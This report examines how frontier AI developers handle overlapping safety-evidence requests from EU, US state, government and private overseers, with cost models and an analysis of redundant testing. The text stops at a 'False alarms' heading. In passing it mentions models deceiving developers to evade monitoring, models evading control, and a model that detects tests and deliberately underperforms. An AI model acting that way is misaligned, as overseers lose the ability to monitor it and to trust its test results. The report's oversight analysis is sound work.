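# Overlapping requests for safety evaluations from the same AI developer

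## Who asks AI developers for safety evidence, and under what powers

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write text and software, answer questions in most fields of knowledge and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. These companies are called frontier developers. Governments worry that these models could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or escape the control of the people running them, so they ask the developers for evidence about what the models can do and how well their safeguards work. Some private research organisations also ask for this evidence. In this report, an overseer is any body that asks a developer for safety evidence, whether a regulator, a government testing institute, or an outside evaluator or auditor.

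By December 2026, a large American AI developer has many overseers. The European Commission can demand its documents and inspect its models. California has required safety reports since January 2026, and New York and Illinois will require them from January 2027. The British and American governments each run an institute that tests models, and private evaluators test them too. These bodies want much of the same information, but nobody planned the system as a whole. A developer's staff may write up the same test five times, and two of those accounts may disagree. A developer could also show its better results to one overseer and withhold its worse ones from all of them. Coordination aims to reduce the duplicated work without making this selective disclosure worse.

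The arrangement grew out of promises that developers made in 2023. In July, seven companies told the White House that outsiders would test their models before release. In November, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models too. Developers' practice remained uneven, and the California Legislature gave this as a reason for making safety reporting compulsory in *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

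### What overseers ask for

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can or will do, or of how well its safeguards hold. To test a capability, evaluators might put the model on a practice computer network and count the machines it breaks into. To test behaviour, they might give it a chance to cheat on a task, with no sign that anyone is watching. To test safeguards, they often spend days trying to get the model to answer a question that its developer has trained it to refuse.

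A model's score on a safety evaluation depends partly on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out the most a model can do. A tester who gives the model a code editor and a hundred attempts will usually find more capability than one who prompts it once. The score also depends on the version tested, since developers keep changing a model up to its release and afterwards. Two overseers can therefore request cyber results for what looks like the same model and receive different scores that are both accurate.

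Overseers ask for documents, test results, access to the model, and incident reports. The documents include the developer's safety policy, technical description of the model, and written risk assessments. The developer may provide test results as a summary, such as the "system card" it publishes with a new model, or in full, with the prompts, settings, and transcripts. An overseer with only the summary has to trust the developer's choice of what to include.

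Access to a model lets an overseer run its own tests. The lowest level of access is the API, the programming interface that ordinary customers use to send text and get text back. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), evaluators may also need the model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it works), logits (the scores it assigns to each possible next word) and chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) under European rules. They may also need a version with few guardrails, which engineers call "helpful only", because they can learn little about a model's knowledge of a pathogen if it refuses to discuss it.

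Incident reports cover things that have already gone wrong, such as the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), an injury to a person, or a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. These reports are due within hours or days, so a developer often has to file before it knows everything that happened.

### Compulsion, agreement and hire

The European Commission and the US states can compel developers by statute to provide safety evidence, and developers that refuse can face financial penalties. Government testing institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), work by agreement. A developer may turn an institute down or offer it less time with the model than it wanted, and the institute can object but cannot compel it. Outside evaluators and auditors depend even more directly on the developer, which chooses them, signs the contract and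 usually pays them.

These categories overlap somewhat. The EU's code of practice expects developers to bring in independent evaluators, and Illinois will require a yearly audit at the developer's expense, so a developer may be hiring an evaluator to meet a legal duty. Some evaluators are not paid by developers at all. METR, a California nonprofit that measures how well AI agents work on their own, has had a policy of taking no fee from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. With any evaluator of this sort, it matters who decides whether unwelcome findings are published.

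### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act, has wider powers than any other overseer. It handles those models directly, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), while other bodies enforce other parts of the Act.

The heaviest duties fall on providers of models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to do harm across the EU market. Kodama and Chen put the working threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations, the sums a computer performs during training. A company that has trained a model with that much computing and deployed it in the EU comes under the safety rules unless the AI Office grants a waiver. All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish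 a summary of their training data. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* lists four further duties for providers of models with systemic risk: they must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. These providers must also notify the Commission once they know they are developing such a model.

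The Act states these duties briefly, and the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice adds detail. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its Safety and Security chapter. Signatories undertake to manage four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Their evaluators should have suitable access, documents, staff and computing power, and the Code recommends giving them at least twenty business days with the model before release. Signatories should also engage independent external evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

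Reporting deadlines under the code depend on the harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within sixty days after that.

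Meta declined to sign the code, so it has to show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's point by point. According to a Commission guideline quoted by Kodama and Chen, such companies may face more requests for information and model access because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. A developer can therefore receive fewer requests by describing its work in a form the overseer already understands.

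#### Requesting information and inspecting models

Two articles of the Act contain most of the relevant powers. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, allows the Commission to ask a provider for the documentation the Act requires the provider to keep, and for any further information needed to judge compliance. A request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission, can also prompt a request. A provider may answer through its lawyers but remains responsible for what they submit.

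*Article 92*, in the European Commission's edition, lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself after consulting the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. It may do so if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from the scientific panel. The AI Office can act on the second ground without first making a written request for information. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and may request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. Under either article, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before making a formal request.

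The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) made clear only in July 2026 how deep that access can go. The Commission may ask for the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure, and the means to inspect and alter the system's state while it runs. It may ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and more. It can also make the provider switch off logging of the inspectors' activity, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. This helps prevent the developer from seeing the inspectors' questions and training the model to handle them.

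Under the same regulation, when the Commission judges whether an expert is independent, it must consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous twelve months. It may therefore doubt the independence of a firm that has spent the year testing models for developers, and few firms have the skills to test models for either developers or the Commission.

Fines are the main sanction. *Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition, caps them at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the Commission can fine a company for refusing an information request without proving any other breach. The Commission can also require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, if it sees a risk of serious damage and an infringement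 appears likely on a first look, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

#### August 2026 and after

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. During that year, the AI Office received information from providers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. In its notice *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission said these dialogues would continue and perhaps intensify. It described them as its first tool of choice, with formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

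The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He found the document, titled "Simple request for information", less simple than its title suggested. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. He thinks the AI Office expected companies to have used the one-year grace period to work out which rules applied to them and to draft their documentation.

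Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests to Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers protect their models and physical sites against theft, whether by people or by an AI. It also asked how they monitor a model's use after public release, what access they give external evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside. Separately, it asked more than thirty companies how they comply with copyright rules. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request, and the company may be fined if it does not answer that one either.

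Virkkunen said that not every provider had received a formal letter, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. Anyone trying to coordinate requests will therefore miss part of what the AI Office has asked for, perhaps the larger part, if they count only formal letters. The questions about external evaluators also mean that one overseer is now collecting evidence about the access others get.

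In the autumn, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which summarises a report by the journalist Maximilian Henning. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what each company had changed in its risk assessment and security as a result. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

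### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have passed laws on frontier models based on a common template. Each covers developers of models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and puts the heavier duties on "large" developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The laws address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

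California's law, SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors and how it secures unreleased model weights. Before or when it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of third-party evaluators. A system card can serve as this report. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. It must report critical safety incidents to the same office within fifteen days. If there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police,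 within twenty-four hours. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates wholly or partly in the state. It requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025, her office announced a new oversight office for it within the state's Department of Financial Services.

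Published summaries of New York's RAISE Act disagree about its thresholds. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, list them as more than $100 million in computing costs and, for a catastrophe, one hundred people. Those figures match the bill the legislature first passed in 2025. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, describes the amended version that will apply, which uses nearly the same definitions as California.

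Illinois went furthest with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. From then on, a large developer may operate a frontier model in the state only if it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a share of the cost of running the law. The statement names the developer's owners and its contacts for official inquiries, and failure to file costs $1,000 a day. Developers must send incident reports within 72 hours to two recipients, the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Penalties follow New York's scale.

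The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays only the framework and audit requirements until 2028. The incident reports, transparency reports and quarterly summaries have no such delay, although Davis Wright Tremaine's summary can be read as putting off all the core duties until then. This leaves a gap in 2027, when the transparency report must summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. A developer that already has a framework for California can presumably use that one.

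The other two states have no equivalent of the annual audit, which begins on 1 January 2028 or ninety days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The developer must hire an independent third party with experience in the safety of frontier models. Neither may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the section of the law that covers the framework and the transparency reports, and assesses the developer's internal controls. It has a right to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may require it to read them on site without taking notes.

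State officials will see less than the auditor does. Within thirty days, the developer publishes a redacted copy of the report and sends that copy to the agency and the attorney general. DLA Piper observes in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) that the law gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted version.

DLA Piper describes all three laws as focused more on transparency and reporting than on restricting how companies build models. State officials collect documents written by the developer, and in Illinois by its auditor, but do not test models themselves. All three laws also allow a developer to comply through an equivalent federal standard.

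### Government institutes and contracted evaluators

AISI is part of the UK government, which set it up as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it in 2025. It tests models from the leading developers, often before release, but cannot compel them to cooperate. It can offer expertise, including access to government specialists in weapons and cyber defence whose knowledge private testers mostly lack. Its American counterpart, CAISSI, is a centre in the US Commerce Department that was called CAISI until 2026. CAISSI's testing began with agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, and Executive Order 14409 now affects the priority its tests receive.

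METR, a private evaluator, is best known for measuring how long a task an AI agent can complete alone. Apollo Research, a private evaluator in London, looks for deception, such as a model hiding its actions from its developer. Each evaluator's agreement with the developer determines what it can ask for. A contract may give the evaluator the helpful-only model or just the public one, and may or may not let it publish without the developer's approval.

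European law has somewhat strengthened the evaluators' position. A signatory to the code that hires an outside evaluator also commits to providing adequate access, information and time. An evaluator that gets four days when the code recommends twenty can cite the code but has no power to enforce it. Since August, the AI Office has been asking developers about this commitment.

### Overlap, duplication and conflict

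Two requests overlap when they cover some of the same subjects, such as when AISI and the AI Office both want to test how well one model can attack computer networks. Overlap can be worthwhile. One team might have better tools or spend longer on elicitation, so the two may learn different things, and a result is more credible if both teams reach it by different methods.

Overlapping requests are duplicative when the second yields no new evidence. California already receives quarterly summaries of a developer's assessments of risk from internal use of its models. From January 2027, Illinois will require them too, under a nearly identically worded provision with the same default schedule. Illinois officials need a copy, but having different staff write a second summary of the same assessments from scratch adds work and could introduce inconsistencies without providing new information.

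Two requests conflict when a developer cannot satisfy both. Differing deadlines rarely cause this, because a developer that reports an incident to both California and Illinois within 72 hours also meets the fifteen-day limit. Logging requirements could cause a conflict. Suppose a developer's published framework promises that it records all access to its unreleased weights. California can penalise the developer for breaking that promise. If the Commission then orders it to switch off logging while inspectors work on those weights, the developer cannot both obey the order and keep the promise. If it noticed the conflict, it could amend the framework, which California permits as long as the developer publishes the change and a justification within thirty days.

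The table sets out the main overseers as they stand in December 2026.

| Overseer | Power | What it may ask for | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office (European Commission) | Compels; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Documents, test results, incident reports, and model access that can include weights and source code | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
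| California Office of Emergency Services; attorney general enforces | Compels; up to $1 million per violation | Incident reports within 15 days, quarterly internal-use summaries; framework and transparency reports go on the developer's website | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, through an office in the Department of Financial Services | Compels; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Incident reports within 72 hours, risk assessments; published framework and transparency reports | From 1 January 2027 |
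| Illinois Emergency Management Agency and attorney general | Compels; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Incident reports within 72 hours, disclosure statement, quarterly summaries, redacted audit report | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| AISI (UK) | Agreement only | Whatever access and information the developer accepts | Often before release |
| CAISSI (US), formerly CAISI | Agreements with developers; Executive Order 14409 also bears on its work | Model access and related information | Often before release |
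| METR, Apollo Research and other contracted evaluators | Terms agreed with the developer | What those terms allow; the EU code recommends at least 20 business days with the model | Usually around a major release |
| Illinois auditors | Contract, with access rights in statute | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents | Yearly from 2028 |

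## Finding the overlap and working out what it costs

The laws alone give a poor picture of how much overseers' requests overlap, because they state duties in general terms and many of the detailed questions reach a developer through letters, calls and contracts. The developer therefore needs a request register, a list of every request it has received with its legal basis, content, model version and deadline. Its staff can then split the requests into comparable items, sort the items, and record how long each one takes to answer.

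### Building the register

A spreadsheet is enough to begin with. Each request gets a row with these fields:

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Overseer | The body and the official who asked, and anyone else who may see the answer |
| Legal basis | The article of the law, contract clause or voluntary agreement, and the penalty for a late or wrong answer |
| Wording | The exact text, or a note of what an official asked for in a meeting |
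| Type of evidence | Document, test result, model access or incident report |
| Model version | The exact version, and whether its safeguards were on |
| Test conditions | The elicitation the overseer expects, such as tools and number of attempts |
| Dates | The period the evidence must cover, and the deadline |
| Answer | What the developer sent, who approved it and how many hours it took |

Informal requests, such as questions the AI Office asks in its dialogues with providers, belong in the register too. Standing duties, such as California's quarterly summaries, also need a row, because they are due even if no official asks for them. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed federal rules on computer security in *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026). The survey leaves out documents that a company produces only when a regulator asks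 for them. That suits a count of published rules, but an AI developer that did the same would miss the AI Office's information requests.

The fields for model version and test conditions are the easiest to leave blank and probably the most important. If AISI asks about a pre-release version, a developer that sends accurate scores for the released version has still given the wrong answer.

An overseer cannot build the whole register because it does not see the others' requests. But it can keep its own requests in the same format and invite the developer to point out any item that an earlier answer already covers.

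### Splitting and sorting requests

An item is one question that staff can answer with one piece of evidence about one model version. Most requests contain several items. The AI Office's August question about theft, for example, contains at least three: how the developer protects the weights against human intruders, how it protects them against an AI acting on its own, and how it secures its buildings. California already requires developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, so the developer has a document that overlaps with the first item. Different staff may have to answer the other two from scratch.

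Two items are identical if one answer, sent unchanged, would satisfy both overseers. They are similar if they draw on the same evidence but the overseers want a different scope, format or period. An item is unique if no other overseer has asked for it. When in doubt, staff should mark a pair as similar, because treating two different questions as identical produces a wrong answer, while separating two identical ones wastes only a few hours.

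Requests for access need more care, even when their wording is identical, because an overlap in the register doesn't mean the second test is a waste.

GAO's *Selected Federal Agencies Need to Coordinate on Requirements and Assessments of States* (2020) sorted requirements in much this way on a large scale. Four federal agencies send US states sensitive data, such as tax and criminal records, and check how the states protect it. GAO matched each agency's rules to 616 security measures from a standard federal catalogue. The agencies had 680 requirements in total, of which 86 were unique to one agency and 390 set a value that differed from at least one other agency's. For instance, the agencies' minimum periods for keeping audit records were one, three, seven and ten years. That left at most 204 requirements, or 30%, that could count as identical.

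GAO describes the 390 as "conflicting", but a state that keeps its records for ten years presumably satisfies all four agencies. Many of the 390 would count as similar under the definitions above. If requests to AI developers follow the same pattern, most of the overlap will be near-matches that somebody has to adapt.

The auditors relied heavily on the shared catalogue to match rules that the agencies had worded differently. AI developers have no catalogue that detailed. The EU's code of practice is probably the nearest substitute, and a signatory could use the code's commitments as headings for sorting items.

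Sorting rules into broader groups is quicker but gives weaker evidence of overlap. For its 2026 survey, GAO found 117 federal cybersecurity regulations from 37 agencies and sorted them by the type of report they require. It counted 48 that require incident reports, 52 that require security plans or other technical information, and 25 that require audits or assessments. Two rules in the same group might require the same information or quite different information, so GAO called them only "potentially duplicative". It also warned that the sorting involved judgment and that others might not reproduce it exactly.

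### Where requests to AI developers coincide

In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes a coarse comparison of nine AI frameworks: six US state bills, the EU code's safety chapter, the commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine call for a published safety framework, a risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks. Most also protect whistleblowers, and many require incident reports.

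The safety framework offers the most scope for reuse. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), considers the duties in California, New York and Illinois similar enough for a single compliance programme. In May 2026, on the day the Illinois House passed its bill, OpenAI moved towards such a programme by releasing a governance framework designed to match all three states' requirements. The EU's requirements are similar, but the code also covers harmful manipulation and a wider range of harms, so a developer could keep the common chapters and add to them.

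The quarterly risk assessment summaries for California and Illinois are nearly identical, but the AI Office may want the full results behind an assessment, so its request is at best similar to the states' requests.

Incident reports cover the same facts but have different definitions and deadlines, which even specialists mix up. CSIS lists Illinois among the states where developers usually have fifteen days to report. Crowell & Moring gives the Illinois limit as 72 hours, which matches the Act. A developer that relied on the CSIS summary could file twelve days late.

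The two sources also disagree about whistleblower protection. Crowell & Moring lists it among the duties that all three states impose, while CSIS reports that New York's legislators removed it from their bill. CSIS's account is more specific, but staff should check both points in the statutes. Either way, these rules mostly require internal policies and notices to employees, so one well-drafted policy could cover several regimes with little new evidence.

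The annual audit in Illinois is the clearest example of a requirement that only one of the three states has, and Crowell & Moring calls it the most demanding part of the states' shared framework. Reusing audit work will save developers little until another state adopts the same requirement.

### What an answer costs

Staff hours are the easiest cost to record. They include the time engineers spend finding the results of a test they ran, explaining the settings and checking the draft. Since few people know any one test well, six requests about it tend to go to the same people, often in the weeks before a release, when they have the least time.

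Legal review adds more work, and it is harder to share between requests. The Commission can fine a provider for a misleading answer, so a lawyer has to check even a paragraph that the provider has already sent to California. The lawyer also decides what is confidential, and that decision can differ between a contract with an evaluator and a filing with a state.

Each outside team with access to a model's weights, or to a version without safeguards, increases the risk that someone will steal or leak the model. The developer also has to vet people, create accounts, isolate machines and watch for misuse. Computing is a separate expense, and a larger one when an overseer wants a fresh run of a long test with many attempts at each task.

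Release delay could cost more than all of these, but it is easy to overstate. Two teams that each take the EU code's twenty business days need eight weeks if they test one after the other, and four if they test at the same time. The developer should count only the days that testing holds up the release. If its own preparations take eight weeks anyway, neither schedule delays the release.

Overlapping requests also take up overseers' time. Few people can test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, and they can't test another model while they are repeating a test. Reading what developers submit takes time too. When the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports from AI developers in 2024, the trade group CCIA (2024) objected partly because officials would have to review so much material so quickly.

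#### An illustrative example

Suppose six overseers each send a developer a list of 40 items, of which 24 are on all six lists and 16 are on that list alone. Writing a new answer takes 10 hours, and adapting an existing one takes 3. These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Hours spent on | Answered separately | With reuse | With identical wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 24 common items, first overseer | 240 | 240 | 240 |
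| The 24 common items, other five overseers | 1,200 | 360 | 0 |
| The 96 unique items | 960 | 960 | 960 |
| **Total** | **2,400** | **1,560** | **1,200** |

The developer can save 840 hours on its own by reusing its answers. The overseers would have to agree on wording to save the other 360. Neither step reduces the 960 hours for unique items, so an overseer that wants to lighten the burden should also ask whether it needs all sixteen of its unique items.

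Readers can substitute their own figures. If *n* overseers each send *m* items, *c* of which are common to all, and it takes *f* hours to write a fresh answer and *a* hours to adapt one, then the total with reuse is *cf* + (*n* − 1)*ca* + *n*(*m* − *c*)*f* hours. If the common items are worded identically, *a* is zero.

The savings shrink quickly under less generous assumptions. If an adaptation takes six hours, reuse brings the total down only to 1,920 hours. If the overseers share 12 items instead of 24, the total falls only to 1,980. The last column is also optimistic because it includes no time for sending identical answers. One hour of legal review for each of those 120 repeat answers would raise that column's total to 1,320 hours. Logging and sorting all 240 items in the register would take another 120 hours, at half an hour per item.

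### Evidence from other fields

In *Regulatory Fragmentation*, the broadest study of overlapping regulation, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2022) examined listed US firms from 1995 to 2019. They used software to sort the text of the Federal Register, the US government's daily record of rules and notices, into 100 topics. To measure how widely each topic was spread across agencies, they squared each agency's share of the text, added the squares and subtracted the sum from one. A topic handled by one agency scores 0, and a topic split 75 to 25 between two agencies scores 0.375. They then weighted each topic's score by the topic's share of a firm's annual report to get the firm's exposure to fragmentation.

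Firms did worse in the year after their exposure rose. An increase of one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between firms, was associated with an increase in overheads of about one cent per dollar of assets, or 3.8% of their standard deviation. Productivity fell by 3.2% of its standard deviation and return on assets by about 5%. Fewer companies entered industries with high exposure and more left them. Small firms also became more likely to exit, a finding added in the version published in the *Journal of Finance* (Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova, 2025).

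The researchers controlled for the amount of regulation and compared firms with others in the same industry and year, so the results are less likely to reflect heavy regulation or a bad year for an industry. To prove causation, they would need something like a sudden reorganisation of agencies that affected some firms much more than others, and they did not find a suitable one.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues also tried to separate repetition from inconsistency. They reasoned that a document agencies write together should contain few contradictions, so any remaining burden should come mostly from repetition. The link between fragmentation and overheads was about a fifth weaker for firms whose main topics agencies mostly handled jointly. The researchers conclude that inconsistency matters more than repetition. The comparison does suggest that inconsistency adds cost, but it is weaker support for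 inconsistency adding more than repetition does, because four-fifths of the link remained. For an AI developer, the finding is a reason to start with the similar items, where overseers ask for nearly the same thing on different terms.

GAO's 2020 audit comes closer to the work of answering overseers. GAO surveyed the states' chief information security officers, and 24 states estimated that at least 188 federal assessments between 2016 and 2018 cost them $43.8 million to $67 million, or roughly $230,000 to $360,000 each. States also reported their average staff time per assessment for each agency, which was more than 300 hours in 97 of 164 cases. The four agencies spent about $45 million over three fiscal years, so counting only the states' costs would have missed a large part of the total.

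Those sums cover the whole cost of the assessments, including the parts that found real weaknesses. GAO did not estimate how much coordination would save. Some of the apparent repetition had a reason. Officials at the tax agency had tried using other agencies' findings but got little from them, because the findings concerned different computer systems. Other examples are harder to justify. One state reported that assessors from different agencies generally asked for the same items, and that its staff had to reproduce the same response each time.

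Industry's own estimates are higher. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) asked for comments on overlapping cybersecurity rules in 2023 and received 86 responses, many from trade associations. According to ONCD's *Summary of the 2023 Cybersecurity Regulatory Harmonization Request for Information* (2024), a financial industry council stated that many security chiefs spend 30% to more than 50% of their time on compliance. Companies with complaints had the most reason to respond, and the council's figure covers all compliance work, not just duplicated work. The figure shows that compliance can take up much of a senior specialist's time, but not how much of that time a shared questionnaire would save.

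### How much this matters to AI developers

Nobody has published a measurement of the burden that overlapping safety requests place on an AI developer. The closest figure is an official forecast for a single set of reports. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed the quarterly reports mentioned above in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). As CCIA notes, the proposal put the burden at 5,000 hours a year across an estimated 15 companies. That averages about 333 hours a year per company, or 83 hours per report. The illustrative example's assumption of 400 hours per overseer is therefore at least plausible in scale.

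CCIA thought quarterly reporting was too burdensome and asked for reports once or twice a year, with 60 days to answer follow-up questions. By contrast, Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that compliance would cost a small fraction of what companies spend on developing a frontier model. He offers no measurement, but the example supports his claim about financial cost: 2,400 hours is little more than one employee's working year, and the state laws' heavier duties apply only to large developers. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) also expressed its cost estimates as a share of the total investment in a model, though it was forecasting the effect of a draft law.

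Share of spending is the wrong measure for some of this burden, however. A developer that can easily afford another lawyer still cannot quickly hire a second person who knows how last month's biological weapons test worked. If the person who does know spends two weeks before a release answering the same question in six formats, the developer may lose two weeks of safety work that money would not replace.

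The burden is also heavier for smaller organisations, because writing a safety framework takes about as long for a company of fifty people as for one of five thousand. The states' revenue threshold exempts small developers from most duties there, but the EU has no such threshold. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) argued that reporting duties could disproportionately burden open-source projects, because these projects do not fit traditional models of ownership.

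Outside evaluators may be the worst affected. One that tests models from five developers could face five contracts, five security procedures and five sets of questions from overseers about its methods. METR's policy is to take no fee for its evaluations, so it would have to pay for that paperwork itself. No study has measured this cost either. Developers and evaluators could start by recording the hours they spend on each item for a year and marking those spent on questions they had already answered for someone else.

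## Deciding which overlap to keep

Once a developer has sorted its register, removing repeated requests for documents usually makes sense. Removing repeated tests can be a mistake, because any evaluator can miss a dangerous capability that another may catch. A second test is most useful if it works differently from the first and if neither team is less careful because the other is also testing.

### What a second test adds

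Suppose each evaluator has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous capability that a model has. If three evaluators test the model and their mistakes are independent, meaning one evaluator's miss doesn't make another's more likely, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

The political scientist Martin Landau used similar reasoning to defend duplication in government in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), when administrators mostly treated overlap between agencies as waste. He opened with a flight that had a rudder problem, which the pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft. Landau called the aircraft "a very redundant system". He argued that adding backups one at a time multiplies reliability, so an organisation can be more reliable than any of its parts. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly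 reliable?* (2022) reproduces the passage.

Landau also thought overlap helped organisations notice their mistakes. *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), from the same blog on defence procurement, quotes his warning that an organisation with the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error. The post's own example is that the US Defense Department was paying more than $400 million per rocket launch on average, and it took a competitor, SpaceX, to show that a launch could cost less than $100 million. AI evaluations have the same problem. A low score from the only tester could mean that the model is weak or that the tester did a poor job of eliciting its capabilities, and it is hard to tell which until another team gets a higher score.

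#### Shared blind spots

Evaluators are unlikely to make fully independent mistakes, because they read the same research and may use the same software. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes Inspect, a testing framework that AISI built for itself and other evaluators. A flaw in Inspect could cause several teams to miss the same capability. A model that recognised tests and deliberately did badly on them could also fool every team.

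Now suppose that half of each team's misses come from a blind spot that all three share. The danger then has a 15% chance of lying in the blind spot, where all three teams miss it. In the other 85% of cases, each team independently misses it 17.65% of the time, which keeps each team's overall miss rate at 30%. The chance that all three miss is then 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.1765³, or about 15.5%, nearly six times the figure for independent teams.

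The table extends the example to other numbers of testers. In the last column, each tester is assumed to have an independent 5% chance of raising a false alarm about a safe model.

| Testers | All miss the danger, if independent | All miss it, if half of misses are shared | At least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 5% |
| 2 | 9% | 17.6% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 15.5% | 14.3% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 15.1% | 18.5% |

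The third column never falls below 15%, however many testers join. Engineers know this limit well. The NASA paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* states the general rule that no amount of redundancy can make a system less likely to fail than all its parts are to fail together from a single cause.

Adding a team that uses a different method can bring the risk of a miss below the limit. If one of these teams is paired with a team that also misses 30% of dangers, but whose misses are unrelated to the first team's, the chance that both miss a danger is 9%. That is lower than any number of teams with the shared blind spot could achieve. Even a fairly poor method helps if its misses are unrelated. When two teams share the blind spot, adding a third team of the same kind lowers the risk of a miss from 17.6% to 15.5%. Adding a team that misses half of all dangers, but for unrelated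 reasons, lowers it to 8.8%.

An overseer that can fund only one more test should prioritize a different method over a different tester. For example, if the first team ran automated hacking challenges, the second might have security experts work with the model for a week or measure how much the model helps people with little training.

The 50% share is an assumption, and the real figure for AI evaluators could be much higher or lower. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, published *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which reports that outsiders who rerun a developer's tests often find coding errors, biased scoring, or results that change with small changes in the prompt. But it does not name a model on which two evaluators reached different findings. It also warns that evaluators' results are hard to compare because the field lacks technical standards.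 To estimate the shared part, overseers would need several teams' results on the same version of a model, with the same safeguards, and some later evidence of what the model could really do.

### False alarms

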